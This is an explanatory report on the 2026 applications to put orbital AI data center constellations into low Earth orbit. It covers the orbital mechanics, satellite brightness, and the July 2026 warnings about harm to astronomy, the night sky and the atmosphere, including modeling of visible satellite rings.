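# Orbital data centers and the warnings of harm to the atmosphere and the night sky

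## What do SpaceX and Blue Origin want to put into orbit?

An orbital data center is a satellite that carries AI chips and runs them on its own solar power. Lasers link many of these satellites into a network that can do some of the work of a data center on the ground. In the first half of 2026, four American companies applied to put fleets of orbital data centers, called constellations, into low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground where most satellites fly. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, asked for up to one million satellites, a plan it now calls Starmind. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, asked for up to 51,600 under the name Project Sunrise. The startups Starcloud and Cowboy Space asked for another 108,000 between them.

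About 15,000 satellites are in orbit today, according to the *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026) by the American nonprofits DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility. In 2015 there were about 1,400 active ones. Most of the growth came from Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, for which the company has launched more than 10,000 satellites. A million more would make the total more than 60 times what it is now.

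In July 2026, environmental groups, astronomers and former officials warned that fleets of this size could do catastrophic harm to the atmosphere and the night sky. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, still approved SpaceX's plan on November 25 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX gets FCC approval to deploy 1 million satellites*).

### Why leave the ground?

The main attraction is energy. A solar panel in the right orbit is always in sunlight, with no clouds or air in the way. It yields roughly three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study of the economics by the research group Forethought. A solar-powered data center on the ground also needs expensive batteries or gas generators for nights and bad weather.

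On the ground, a new data center can wait several years for a connection to the power grid. Some AI companies have installed their own gas turbines instead, but turbine makers also have long backlogs. A data center in orbit needs no grid connection, land or local building permit. It also has no neighbors to win over, which matters more as protests against data centers spread. Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* quotes the real estate firm JLL on the appeal of power without "grid interconnection, backup generation, or terrestrial permitting constraints."

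The companies also make an environmental argument. In its application, SpaceX promised to operate while "significantly reducing the environmental impact associated with terrestrial data centers" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space*, 2026). Both sides of the dispute therefore claim to be protecting the environment, and which claim is stronger depends largely on which effects one counts.

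Cooling is a less clear advantage. Satellites need no chillers or cooling towers because they radiate heat into the vacuum, and SpaceX advertises this as "superior cooling" on its *Starmind* page. But without air or water to carry heat away quickly, a satellite can shed it only as infrared radiation, so the more power its chips draw, the more surface it needs. Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of the space construction company Rendezvous Robotics, described the hardware to Axios as "little volcanoes of servers." Forethought still found the problem manageable, putting the cooling hardware at 2 to 5% of the total cost. That estimate assumes lightweight carbon radiators that nobody has yet deployed at the necessary scale. The design matters for the sky because power and cooling both come from large flat panels, which make up most of an orbital data center.

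It is less clear what work the satellites would do. JLL thinks space is better suited to energy-hungry jobs that can wait, such as training AI models, than to answering users' queries. But Forethought expects orbital data centers to mostly run finished models, at least early on, because links between satellites carry too little data for training. The design SpaceX has shown fits Forethought's view better, since each satellite amounts to a single server rack, and training a large model takes thousands of chips linked by very fast connections. The satellites would send their answers by laser to Starlink satellites, which would pass them to the ground.

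### The four applications

A company needs a license from the FCC to operate satellites from the United States. Congress requires the agency to decide whether granting a license would serve "the public interest, convenience, and necessity." The FCC received the four applications within about fifteen weeks of one another.

| Company | Constellation | Filed in 2026 | Satellites (up to) | Altitude |
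|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Starmind | January 30 | 1,000,000 | 500–2,000 km |
| Starcloud | Starcloud Orbital Datacenter System | February 4 | 88,000 | 600–850 km |
| Blue Origin | Project Sunrise | March 19 | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km |
| Cowboy Space | Stampede | May 11 | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km |

The four companies' plans total 1,159,600 satellites. SpaceX's Starmind accounts for 86% of them, so claims about "more than a million satellites" are mostly about Starmind. The other three companies alone would still put up ten times as many satellites as are now in orbit.

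All four figures are maximums. Operators often file for more orbits than they use. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) counts roughly 145 launches a year of SpaceX's Starship rocket as approved or cleared so far, and the company would need far more.

The FCC's notice *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists two kinds of orbit for SpaceX's satellites. Some would fly in Sun-synchronous orbits, which are near-polar and keep a fixed angle to the Sun, and others in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. According to SpaceNews' *SpaceX files plans for million-satellite orbital data center constellation*, the Sun-synchronous satellites would handle work that needs constant computing power, and the 30-degree ones would handle peaks in demand.

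SpaceX gave more details of the design in a letter of May 29. In *Rings in the Sky*, the astronomers Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026) used the letter to build a computer model of the fleet, with 598,720 satellites in Sun-synchronous orbits at altitudes of 565 to 1,002 km and 599,400 in orbits tilted 26 to 32 degrees, at 550 to 978 km. They noted that the entries add up to 1,198,120, although SpaceX gave the total as one million. According to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, the FCC's approval covers altitudes from 500 to 1,002 km, which leaves out the upper two-thirds of the range in the January application.

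Other projects have not yet filed a large application with the FCC. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for satellites with its own AI chips, and it hopes to launch a prototype around 2027. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation already has 12 working satellites in orbit, which have run a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The European Union also has plans (Kathryn Hulick, Sky & Telescope, 2026). SpaceX intends to start deploying satellites by the thousand as soon as late 2027, and Cowboy Space has scheduled its first launch for 2028.

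### How a dawn-dusk orbit works

Most of these satellites would fly in a dawn-dusk orbit, a type of Sun-synchronous orbit that stays above the line between day and night. This keeps them in sunlight nearly all the time. The warnings about a visible ring depend on this choice of orbit.

An orbit is like a hoop around the Earth. If nothing turned the hoop, it would keep the same direction relative to the distant stars as the Earth traveled around the Sun. A hoop that faced the Sun squarely in March would be edge-on to it by June, and a satellite a few hundred kilometers up would then spend more than a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow.

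The Earth's shape can keep an orbit's angle to the Sun fixed. The planet bulges slightly at the equator, and the extra mass tugs on a satellite in a way that would tilt its orbit toward the equator. Like a spinning top that leans without falling, the orbit instead swivels slowly around the Earth's axis. Its speed and direction depend on the orbit's height and tilt. An orbit that runs exactly over the poles does not swivel, while one tilted a few degrees past them swivels eastward, the same direction in which the Earth moves around the Sun. With the right tilt for its height, the orbit makes one full turn a year, or a little less than one degree a day, and its angle to the Sun stays the same.

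Boley and colleagues give the condition for a circular orbit as

cos *i* = −(2*ω* / 3*J*₂*n*) × (*a* / *R*)²

Here *i* is the tilt of the orbit to the equator, *ω* the rate of swivel needed (one turn a year), *n* the satellite's own angular speed, *a* its distance from the Earth's center and *R* the Earth's radius. *J*₂, about 0.00108, measures the bulge. The minus sign makes the tilt larger than 90 degrees, so the orbit leans past the poles. The bulge pulls more weakly at higher altitudes, so the tilt has to increase from about 97 degrees at 500 km to about 104 degrees at 1,800 km. Blue Origin gives the same range of tilts in its application.

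The operator must also choose the angle the orbit keeps to the Sun. In a dawn-dusk orbit, satellites cross the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time. One side of the satellite can then face the Sun on every orbit while the other stays in shade, which also helps the radiators. The northward crossing can be at 6 a.m. or 6 p.m., and an operator can use both kinds of orbital plane. Boley and colleagues infer that SpaceX and Blue Origin plan to use both, which would form two sets of rings that cross in an X. The satellites would pass over people on the ground when the sky is dark or darkening but the satellites are still in full sun.

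### The season of shadow

Most of the proposed satellites would pass through the Earth's shadow for part of the year, although SpaceX promises "continuous solar power" on its Starmind page and says "It's always sunny in space". The plane of their orbit rotates around the Earth's axis, which is tilted 23.4 degrees relative to the Earth's path around the Sun. Around one solstice, the tilts of the axis and the orbit add up, and part of the orbit falls in the Earth's shadow. Around the other, they partly cancel, and the whole orbit is in sunlight.

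A dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km leans about 8 degrees past the poles. Added to Earth's 23.4-degree tilt, that turns the orbit about 31 degrees away from facing the Sun, and at that angle a satellite would have to fly nearly 1,100 km up to clear Earth's shadow. But a higher orbit also has to lean further. Boley and colleagues calculate that a satellite must therefore fly above about 1,400 km to have sunlight all year. Lower satellites have an eclipse season, when they pass through shadow on every orbit, about once every 90 minutes.

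All the satellites that Starcloud and Cowboy Space have applied for would orbit below 1,400 km, as would all those in SpaceX's revised design. Only the upper layers of Project Sunrise would be high enough to avoid Earth's shadow entirely. SpaceX's satellites at 30 degrees inclination differ from the others because they would go in and out of shadow all year round.

Passing through Earth's shadow only slightly reduces the total energy a dawn-dusk satellite collects. The same geometry puts a satellite at 600 km in shadow for about 20 minutes of each 97-minute orbit at the worst of the season, which lasts roughly three months. Over a whole year it would be in sunlight about 96% of the time, and near 1,000 km the figure rises to 98 or 99%, so the phrase "near-constant" in SpaceX's application is fair. The shadow is more of an engineering problem, because on each pass through it the satellite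 has to run on batteries or pause its work, and its temperature swings widely. This gives the companies a reason to prefer higher orbits, where satellites also stay sunlit for more of the night as seen from the ground.

### Size, power and mass

The first applications contained almost no details about the satellites. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who keeps a widely used catalog of spacecraft, guessed "probably 100 meters (330 feet) tip to tip" when Hulick asked, and details from Musk in March suggested 170 meters. In June SpaceX showed a smaller design, the AI1, which is 20 meters high and has a wingspan of 70 meters, wider than a Boeing 747-8's (TechSpot, 2026).

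A satellite's area matters more for the night sky than its wingspan, because area determines how much sunlight it can reflect. In its May letter, SpaceX gave a cross-section of about 800 square meters, including the body, radiators and solar panels. Boley and colleagues used that figure in their model and assumed the same for Blue Origin, for which they had no detailed figures. They later added a footnote about mid-September letters to the FCC, in which SpaceX raised the possibility of 1,500 square meters, Starcloud gave 1,320 and Cowboy Space 3,870. The solar panels of the International Space Station, the largest structure in orbit, cover 2,250 square meters. Gizmodo reported that BlueBird 6, a phone-service satellite that its maker calls the largest commercial satellite, has an antenna of 223 square meters. Even at 800 square meters, each SpaceX satellite would have more than three times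 the area of that antenna.

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. Brighter objects have lower magnitudes, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. The faintest stars visible to the naked eye under a very dark sky are about magnitude 6. The International Astronomical Union asks operators to keep satellites fainter than magnitude 7 at altitudes up to 550 km, and fainter still above that, with a limit of about 7.6 at 1,000 km. Satellites that met the limit would be invisible to the naked eye.

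SpaceX's power figures for its AI1 satellite have grown since the summer. The version presented in June would supply its chips with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, about the draw of one rack of Nvidia's AI processors. In October Musk wrote that each AI1 would carry more than 250 kilowatts of solar panels, about 20% more than the space station generates. In *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, Jin (2026) also gives an average of 160 to 210 kilowatts and a span of over 75 meters.

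The satellites' mass matters a great deal for the atmosphere, but it is harder to determine. SpaceX's Starmind page lists a ratio of 70 kilowatts per ton instead of a weight. That implies about two tons for the June design and, if the ratio still holds, about three and a half tons for the satellite at 250 kilowatts. Estimates based on launch capacity are similar. Jin cites estimates of up to 30 to 50 satellites per Starship flight, and Forethought puts the payload of a fully reusable Starship at 150 tons, so each satellite in a full load would weigh three to five tons. These are inferences from round numbers, and SpaceX plans several versions of the hardware.

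### Five years, then down

The companies estimate in their filings that each satellite will last about five years, partly because of its chips. No technician can replace a failed processor in orbit, as one would on the ground. Forethought assumes that an orbital data center loses about 9% of its computing power a year to such failures, which would leave it with 62% after five years. By then, newer chips would also outperform those still working.

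If each satellite works for five years, SpaceX would have to launch and dispose of 200,000 a year, or about one every three minutes, to keep a million in operation. Operators usually dispose of a satellite by lowering it into the atmosphere, where friction and compression heat it until most of it melts and vaporizes. Much of the metal ends up in the stratosphere, the layer of air from roughly 10 to 50 km up. The stratosphere contains the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

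The figure of 200,000 re-entries a year that DarkSky International and its fellow petitioners use assumes that every satellite will re-enter the atmosphere. SpaceX has also raised the option of moving some to orbits above 2,000 km instead. In its March comments on the application, NASA complained of "minimal details" on how many satellites would re-enter, how many would move higher, and when.

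## What did the experts warn of in July 2026?

The first warning came from astronomers. On July 1 the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs several of the world's largest telescopes in Chile, responded to proposals for more than 1.7 million satellites of all kinds. In *Beyond the limit* (2026), ESO warned of "devastating consequences for astronomy" and said that no more than 100,000 satellites should orbit the Earth, all of them too faint for the naked eye. The limit rests on modeling by the ESO astronomer Hainaut, who estimated in *Large or bright satellite constellations* (2026) how many trails the proposed fleets would leave in telescope images and how much they would brighten the whole sky. *Astronomy & Astrophysics* had accepted the study for publication. "This is not a hard number," Hainaut said of the 100,000, as quoted by Jain in *The night sky could get three times brighter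 as new satellites launch*. At that level, astronomers would lose about as much data to satellites as they already lose to causes such as bad weather.

### The petition of July 8

A week later, DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility petitioned the FCC about the four data center applications. Lawyers at Earthjustice, a nonprofit environmental law organization, filed the petition for them. It has 27 pages and 113 footnotes, many of which cite scientific studies or the companies' filings.

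The groups' main request is for a programmatic review, a single environmental impact statement that covers related projects together. They want the FCC to license no orbital data centers until it has finished one, and to treat the petition as a formal objection to each application in the meantime. They argue that the National Environmental Policy Act requires such a review, although the FCC's rules presume that satellites don't need one.

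In the review, the FCC would compare the full plans with alternatives. One is to license nothing. Another is a trial with anything from a handful of satellites to a few hundred. The petitioners also want the agency to look at other orbits and other spacecraft designs, and they complain that no applicant has shown why it needs tens of thousands of satellites, let alone a million. They list several conditions that the FCC could attach to a license:

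- a binding brightness limit of magnitude 7
- removal from orbit within two years of the end of a satellite's mission, where the current rule allows five
- licenses in stages, with a study of the effects before each new stage
- limits on stray radio emissions from the computers on board
- disposal orbits that reduce reflections, pollution and collision risk
- insurance or bonds to cover the cost of collisions
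- plans to capture old satellites and guide them down safely, with the money set aside in advance

The groups did not ask for a permanent ban, since most of these conditions would make sense only if the FCC later licensed some orbital data centers.

Their public statements were sharper. In Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*, Ruskin Hartley, executive director of DarkSky International, said the projects "could permanently alter the night sky as we know it." Tim Whitehouse, who heads Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, called it "reckless" to allow a million orbiting data centers without a review. Space.com used the word in its headline the next day (Gohd, 2026, *'Reckless' space-based data centers lack environmental review*). Jan Hasselman, senior attorney at Earthjustice, said the groups would sue if they had to.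 All three spoke as campaigners or lawyers, and the scientific case rests on the studies in the footnotes. The FCC did not respond to a request for comment from Hiar (2026, *Billionaires want data centers in space*).

### Fifty thousand mirrors

On July 10, two days after the petition, the FCC licensed a test satellite for Reflect Orbital, a California startup that wants to sell sunlight after dark by reflecting it from orbit with large mirrors. The company hopes to serve solar power plants, farms, construction sites and rescue teams in disaster zones. The license covers only the test satellite, Eärendil-1, which has a mirror 18 meters on each side and is expected by the company to launch by the end of 2026. But Reflect Orbital plans to have 1,000 mirrors in orbit by the end of 2028, 5,000 by 2030 and 50,000 by 2035. The petitioners asked the FCC to include all 50,000 in its review.

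The mirrors would carry no AI chips, but they would share the dawn-dusk orbit with the data centers and would be much harder to dim. Data center operators can try darker materials or turn the panels away from the ground. As Jain points out, a mirror that did not reflect sunlight would have no purpose.

A mirror would look four times as bright as the full Moon from inside the patch of ground it lights, according to Todd (2026) in *This is one hour of satellite trails over the world's darkest sky*. People outside the beam would also see it, because some of the light leaks sideways and the air scatters it further. In *Cantidad prevista de dispersión de la luz causada por los 50.000 satélites* (2026), ESO simulated the effect on the sky above its telescopes and found that the full fleet would make it up to three or four times as bright as it is now, even if no mirror were aimed at the observatory.

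Reflect Orbital answered that it tests and measures at every stage and is commissioning independent research on the effects. The American Astronomical Society, the main professional body for astronomers in the US, objected to the license even for the one test satellite. It pointed to filings in which the company acknowledges that the reflection could permanently damage the eye of someone looking through a mid-sized telescope.

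### An artificial ring

About July 22, Space.com published Pultarova's *An artificial 'Saturn's ring' of satellites could soon fill the sky* (2026), which brought the image of a ring around the Earth to a wide audience. The idea came from Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham. He reasoned that every company that wants constant sunlight needs the same narrow family of orbits, so that many satellites would fit only if the fleets were stacked one above another. From the ground they would look like a band of lights, close together and all moving the same way. "The impact on the night sky would be absolutely catastrophic," Lewis said.

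Lewis spoke of the data centers as if they would all be in this plane. But Blue Origin's satellites would probably form two bands that cross in an X, and SpaceX's May design puts about half of its satellites in the 30-degree orbits, outside the ring.

Samantha Lawler, an astronomer at the University of Regina in Canada and a co-author of *Rings in the Sky*, said the band would cross the sky twice a day, between about 6 and 8 p.m. and before dawn. It would do more harm in winter, when those hours are dark. Even after it set, its scattered light could brighten the sky for up to two more hours. Lawler expected telescopes to do "a lot less science for the same cost" and thought the search for asteroids near the Earth would suffer badly.

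The third expert, the astronomer and dark-sky advocate John Barentine, spoke mainly about the mirrors. He said that satellites and debris already form mostly invisible rings around the Earth, and that projects like Reflect Orbital would turn them into "bright reflective tracks."

Paraphrasing Lewis, Pultarova also wrote that the band would be much brighter than any star or planet "and even the full moon." This comparison counts the mirrors and the data centers together. Pultarova attributed the extreme brightness to the mirrors, each of which would be at least as bright as Venus.

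A rough calculation shows that the full-Moon comparison applies to a sky with Reflect Orbital's whole fleet of 50,000 mirrors in it and does not apply to the data centers alone. The full Moon gives about 2,000 times as much light as Venus. Someone directly beneath the ring would have about one in seven of its satellites above the horizon, or some 7,000 of the mirrors. If each were as bright as Venus, the mirrors alone would outshine the Moon. The same person might also have 90,000 of SpaceX's data centers in view. To match the Moon, each data center would have to be as bright as one of the three or four brightest stars. At magnitude 7, their combined light would be about one eight-hundredth of the Moon's.

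### How "catastrophic" came to describe the planet

The word "catastrophic" referred to different harms that summer. On July 1, it was about astronomy, in the headline of Pultarova's *The growing number of satellites in orbit could soon make telescopes obsolete* (2026), a report on the ESO study. A week later, the petitioners used it once, writing that a million data centers threatened "potentially catastrophic forms and quantities of atmospheric pollution." Lewis used it about the night sky.

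On July 23, the Guardian ran the headline "Space datacenters proposed by Musk and Bezos 'catastrophic' for planet." The petitioners never called the plans catastrophic for the planet, and the newspaper left out the word "potentially." By then the critics also included two former US officials: Steve Volz, who had run the satellite service of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and Cole Donovan, who had worked on science policy at the White House.

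Other outlets moved further from the original. The News International's *Space datacenters could catastrophically pollute Earth, groups warn* (2026) credited the groups with a warning of "staggering levels of pollution." That phrase is not in the petition, where "staggering" describes the change to the night sky. On July 29 the Chinese technology site IT之家 attributed the warning of catastrophe for the Earth to the petition itself, in *亿万富翁想把数据中心“送上天”，科学家警告将造成生态灾难* (2026). After the FCC approved Starmind in November, the campaign site Care2 linked to the Guardian's article and said that scientists foresaw catastrophe for "the Earth and everything living on it" (Care2, *Musk's 1 Million AI Data Centers in Space Would Be "Catastrophic" for Planet*).

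The broader reading has some basis, because the petitioners listed damage to the climate, the ozone layer and human health among the possible effects. Earthjustice also wrote of "irreparable environmental harm to our planet" in its press release. But they raised these as risks for the FCC to investigate.

### The evidence in July

The warnings contain at least five separate claims, and the evidence for some was much better than for others.

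Computer models predicted the visible ring. In March the American Astronomical Society had sent the FCC preliminary simulations of a million satellites, with tens of thousands easily visible to the naked eye. The simulations showed "far more visible satellites than stars" for much of the night over much of the globe. Lawler's group had made its own simulated pictures of the sky, but Lawler cautioned that these relied on public data and might not match the real satellites. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the group's work. Both groups had to assume how bright the satellites would be, because no applicant had explained how it would dim them.

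Astronomers had firmer evidence of harm to their own work, since today's satellites already interfere with it. The petitioners cite one study that found a sharp rise in Starlink streaks in images from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a telescope survey in California, and another that detected unintended radio emissions from Starlink satellites with LOFAR, a European radio telescope. The figures for larger fleets are projections, such as an estimate that satellites could spoil a third of the Hubble Space Telescope's images.

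The evidence on wildlife and human health was less direct. The petitioners cited research on bats, seabirds, insects, grassland plants and cancer, but much of it concerned lamps on the ground. Those studies show that light at night can do harm, but they don't establish how much harm the fainter, more diffuse light of satellites would do.

Scientists had measured the metal pollution from re-entry but were less sure of its effects. A team led by Daniel Murphy reported in 2023 that particles in the stratosphere contained metals from spacecraft. In 2026 another team described a plume of lithium from a single Falcon 9 upper stage that had burned up. The petitioners also cite modeling in which large-scale re-entries changed atmospheric temperatures. They add that metal dust might affect the Earth's magnetic field, though they call this speculative.

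The warning about launch exhaust relied partly on a 2010 model by Martin Ross and colleagues. They calculated that if rockets burning hydrocarbon fuel flew 1,000 times a year for a decade, their black carbon, or soot, would build up in the stratosphere and disturb the Earth's energy balance about as much as ordinary air travel does. SpaceX's Starship burns methane, which also produces soot, though the effect depends heavily on the amount.

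In November, Eloise Marais and Connor Barker of University College London estimated that Starmind itself would require at least 5,000 Starship launches a year, compared with about 330 orbital launches worldwide in 2025, and would increase total launch emissions more than 150-fold. They had to make major assumptions because SpaceX had not published some of the basic data (Tangermann, 2026, *Putting One Million SpaceX Data Centers in Space*).

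The last claim was about collisions. The science academies of the G7 countries put the number of objects in orbit larger than 10 centimeters at 28,000. The claim also drew on a 1978 theory by Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais that fragments from one collision could cause others and, in the worst case, start a chain reaction that makes an orbit unusable. But the academies call predicting when that would happen "a complex task".

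The petitioners also warn of debris that reaches the ground, citing a calculation that fewer than 75,000 satellites would carry a 40% risk of killing or injuring someone. Outsiders could not yet properly calculate the risk of collisions for the data centers themselves. NASA had told the FCC in April that Starcloud's application did not contain enough information to do so.

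## Would the satellites form a visible ring?

In July, the ring was still a rough idea backed by preliminary simulations. On August 3, Boley and colleagues posted *Rings in the Sky*, in which they simulated the orbits of every satellite in three proposed fleets and worked out what people would see at different latitudes, hours and seasons. They found that, unless the satellites were made much dimmer, they would form bright bands after dusk and before dawn and could outnumber the visible stars by about 100 to 1.

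Whether anyone would really see this depends mostly on how closely the companies line up the orbits and how much they dim the satellites.

### Three layouts

Cowboy Space seems to want all 20,000 of its satellites in a single ring of dawn-dusk orbits, the simplest layout. Blue Origin's satellites would form two bands that cross in an X. Successive altitude layers would alternate between the bands, so that satellites in one never cross the paths of those in the other. SpaceX would combine an X with a shell around the tropics and subtropics, formed by the half of its satellites in 30-degree orbits. Boley and colleagues write that, from the ground, SpaceX's whole fleet would look like "overalls rotating across the sky." They did not model Starcloud's 88,000 satellites.

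The companies' filings give only a few sample orbits for each fleet, so the three astronomers used layouts that Jonathan McDowell had compiled from public sources and conversations with operators. They modeled two versions of each fleet because the filings don't specify how precisely the orbital planes would line up. In the tight version, every plane in the rings crosses the equator at exactly 6 a.m. or 6 p.m. local time, except that Cowboy Space's planes cross 48 minutes later. In the relaxed version, each plane is shifted randomly by up to 10 degrees, or 40 minutes of local time, in either direction.

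This small change greatly alters the view. The tight version produces well-defined bands, but in the relaxed version the bands spread across much of the sky, so people would see scattered moving lights and no clear ring. An operator might choose the relaxed version to keep satellites safely apart.

SpaceX's plans so far point toward the tight version. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed with the FCC in March, lists 44 Sun-synchronous layers, each with a single orbital plane of more than 11,000 satellites. The satellites in each plane would be about 4 km apart. Seen from directly below, neighbors would appear a quarter to a third of a degree apart, less than the width of the full Moon. SpaceX also wrote that it is considering orbital tilts that would keep the layers in fixed positions relative to one another.

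Boley and colleagues used two computer programs that members of the team had written independently. One grew out of their 2022 study of Starlink and similar fleets and follows each satellite's motion under gravity. The other is a Python program that they built as a check. Both calculate which satellites are in sunlight, where each one appears in the local sky, how far away it is and how bright it looks. The results agreed, which makes a programming error unlikely, but both programs use the same assumptions about the orbits and the satellites.

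### How bright would one satellite be?

None of the companies has published enough detail to calculate the brightness of its satellites exactly. Boley and colleagues therefore treated each one as a matte gray sphere, which scatters sunlight without any mirror-like flashes. They calculate its magnitude *V* as

*V* = −26.77 − 2.5 log₁₀[(2*ζ* / 3π²) × ((π − *φ*) cos *φ* + sin *φ*)] + 5 log₁₀ *R* + *kχ*

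The first number is the Sun's magnitude. *ζ* is the satellite's cross-section in square meters multiplied by its reflectivity, the share of sunlight it reflects. *φ* is the angle at the satellite between the Sun and the observer, which determines how much of the sunlit side the observer can see, as with the phases of the Moon. *R* is the distance in meters. The last term accounts for light lost in the air. In it, *k* is 0.15 magnitudes and *χ* is the amount of air in the line of sight, which is 1 when looking straight up.

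A satellite passing overhead at sunset at an altitude of 1,000 km would be about as bright as Altair, one of the dozen brightest stars in the night sky. With SpaceX's cross-section of 800 square meters and an assumed reflectivity of 0.2, *ζ* is 160. Sunlight arrives horizontally and the observer looks straight up, so *φ* is 90 degrees. The cosine is then 0 and the sine 1, so the part of the formula that contains *φ* equals 1. This leaves 320 / 3π², or 10.8, inside the logarithm, which contributes −2.58 magnitudes. The distance of one million meters contributes +30. The formula gives a magnitude of 0.65, or 0.80 after the loss in the air.

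The International Astronomical Union's limit of magnitude 7 holds up to 550 km. Above that, it is

7 + 2.5 log₁₀(altitude / 550 km)

At 1,000 km, the limit is about magnitude 7.65. The satellite in the example is seven magnitudes brighter, so it would have to be about 600 times dimmer to comply. It would then look as faint as a ball of the same gray material about 1.3 meters across.

The limit keeps satellites invisible to the naked eye and protects the detectors of large telescopes from overload. It becomes stricter with altitude because higher satellites move more slowly across the sky, so their light falls on each part of a detector for longer. The astronomers' union also asks operators to stay below 600 km, where satellites spend more of the night in the Earth's shadow. Both recommendations are voluntary, and nearly all the dawn-dusk satellites in the three plans would fly above that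 height.

### More satellites than stars

The table shows how many satellites Boley and colleagues would expect in the tight version at a latitude of 30 degrees in winter. The counts for SpaceX and Blue Origin are for 6 p.m., and those for Cowboy Space are for 7 p.m., when its ring is higher in a dark sky.

| Objects in view | SpaceX | Blue Origin | Cowboy Space | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter than magnitude 5, more than 10° above the horizon | 79,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 470 |
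| Brighter than magnitude 3, whole sky | 66,000 | 4,400 | 1,300 | 56 |
| Brighter than magnitude 0, whole sky | 5,100 | 280 | 320 | about 1 at most |

Magnitude 5 is roughly the faintest that people can see under a moderately light-polluted sky. Even in the smallest of the three fleets, the satellites brighter than that would outnumber the stars brighter than that by three to one. The relaxed version changes these counts very little. In the first row, SpaceX would have 75,000 satellites and Blue Origin 5,700. Lining up the orbits differently would change the pattern in the sky but would hide almost none of the satellites.

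Far fewer satellites are visible today. Rayworth, Vida and colleagues recorded satellites over Ontario for 36 nights in late 2024 (*Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits*, 2026). They estimate that an observer there with a dark sky would have about 140 satellites of magnitude 6.5 or brighter overhead at any moment during the busy hours around dusk and dawn.

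The star count used for comparison assumes excellent eyesight and a very dark site. But at 6 p.m. on the winter solstice at this latitude, the Sun is only 11 or 12 degrees below the horizon, so the sky would still be slightly bright and the faintest stars and satellites would not yet be visible. The thousands of satellites brighter than magnitude 3 would be easy to see.

Even if every satellite were 100 times dimmer, those brighter than magnitude 0 in the table would still be brighter than magnitude 5. SpaceX would have 5,100 of them in the sky, about ten times the number of stars that bright. This is why Boley and colleagues write that the companies need to dim their satellites "by orders of magnitude" below the gray sphere.

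### When and where the ring would show

A satellite 1,000 km up is above the horizon for everyone within about 3,400 km of the point beneath it, which is 30 degrees of the Earth's circumference. Near the equator, the ring passes overhead at about 6 p.m. The Earth then turns by 15 degrees an hour and carries the observer away from the ring, which sinks in the west and sets about two hours later. In the morning, the ring rises in the east at about 4 a.m. and is overhead at about 6 a.m.

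How dark the sky is during those hours depends on the season. In summer at low and middle latitudes, the Sun is still up when the ring is highest, and the ring is low or gone by nightfall. In winter, the ring is high when the sky is already nearly dark. Boley and colleagues expect winter observers at around 50 degrees north or south to see parts of the rings as soon as darkness falls.

Nearer the poles, the ring would never set. The satellites pass close to both poles on every orbit, so part of the ring would always be within 30 degrees, measured across the Earth's surface, of anyone beyond about 60 degrees latitude. In winter it would be visible all night. The astronomers give the example of Inuvik, Canada, at 68 degrees north, where the Sun does not rise at the December solstice and Blue Origin's rings would be in the sky for 24 hours. Research stations in Antarctica would have the same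 view in June.

The rings would have gaps, however, because most of the satellites would fly too low to avoid the Earth's shadow all year. In December, the northern parts of Cowboy Space's only ring and one of SpaceX's two rings would be dark. In June, all of Cowboy Space's ring would be lit, so people in Antarctica would see much more of it in their midwinter than people in the Arctic would in theirs.

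For most people, the dawn-dusk satellites would be below the horizon at midnight, and Hainaut likewise expects them to be above it only during twilight. In an early warning, quoted in Pultarova's *SpaceX plan for 1 million orbiting AI data centers could ruin astronomy*, the astronomer John Barentine said that the data centers would be fully sunlit "even as seen from the ground at midnight." That is true near the poles, but not for most people.

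SpaceX's other satellites, in the 30-degree orbits, would not form a ring. They would look like today's Starlinks, only larger and far more numerous. They would be most numerous over the tropics and the lower middle latitudes, and seen from 50 degrees north or south they would climb only about 10 degrees above the horizon. Higher satellites stay lit longer after dusk. Rayworth and colleagues calculate that, at latitudes up to 35 degrees, satellites at 550 km are visible for a little over three hours a night, counting evening and morning together, and those at 1,200 km for seven to ten hours. SpaceX's shell would reach up to 978 km, so the visibility of its upper layers would fall between those figures.

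### How far can the model be trusted?

The gray sphere is the weakest part of the model. A real data center consists mostly of flat panels, which can be much fainter or much brighter than a sphere of the same size. If a panel faces the Sun squarely, someone directly below at dusk sees it edge-on and gets very little light from it. If it tilts by the right amount, it can flash like a mirror, as the older Iridium phone satellites did. The sphere is roughly an average of these cases. Boley and colleagues chose it because, with a reflectivity of 0.2, it had matched the average brightness of Starlink satellites in 2020 and 2021. They present it as a reference value and expect that any serious effort to dim the satellites would make them much fainter.

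The satellites' sizes are also uncertain. The team used SpaceX's 800 square meters for all three fleets, but the larger figures that companies filed in September suggest this is too small. In the formula, Cowboy Space's 3,870 square meters would make each of its satellites nearly five times as bright, and SpaceX's possible 1,500 would make each of its satellites nearly twice as bright.

The model also simplifies in the same direction by treating every satellite as if it were in its final orbit and under full control. Starlink satellites usually take months to climb to their working altitude and months to come down. If each trip takes two months of a five-year life, about 7% of a fleet is in transit at any time. In a fleet of a million, that is about 70,000 satellites flying lower and often at unusual angles, which can make them brighter. About 1% of Starlink satellites have failed in orbit,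 and large panels that tumble out of control could produce frequent flashes.

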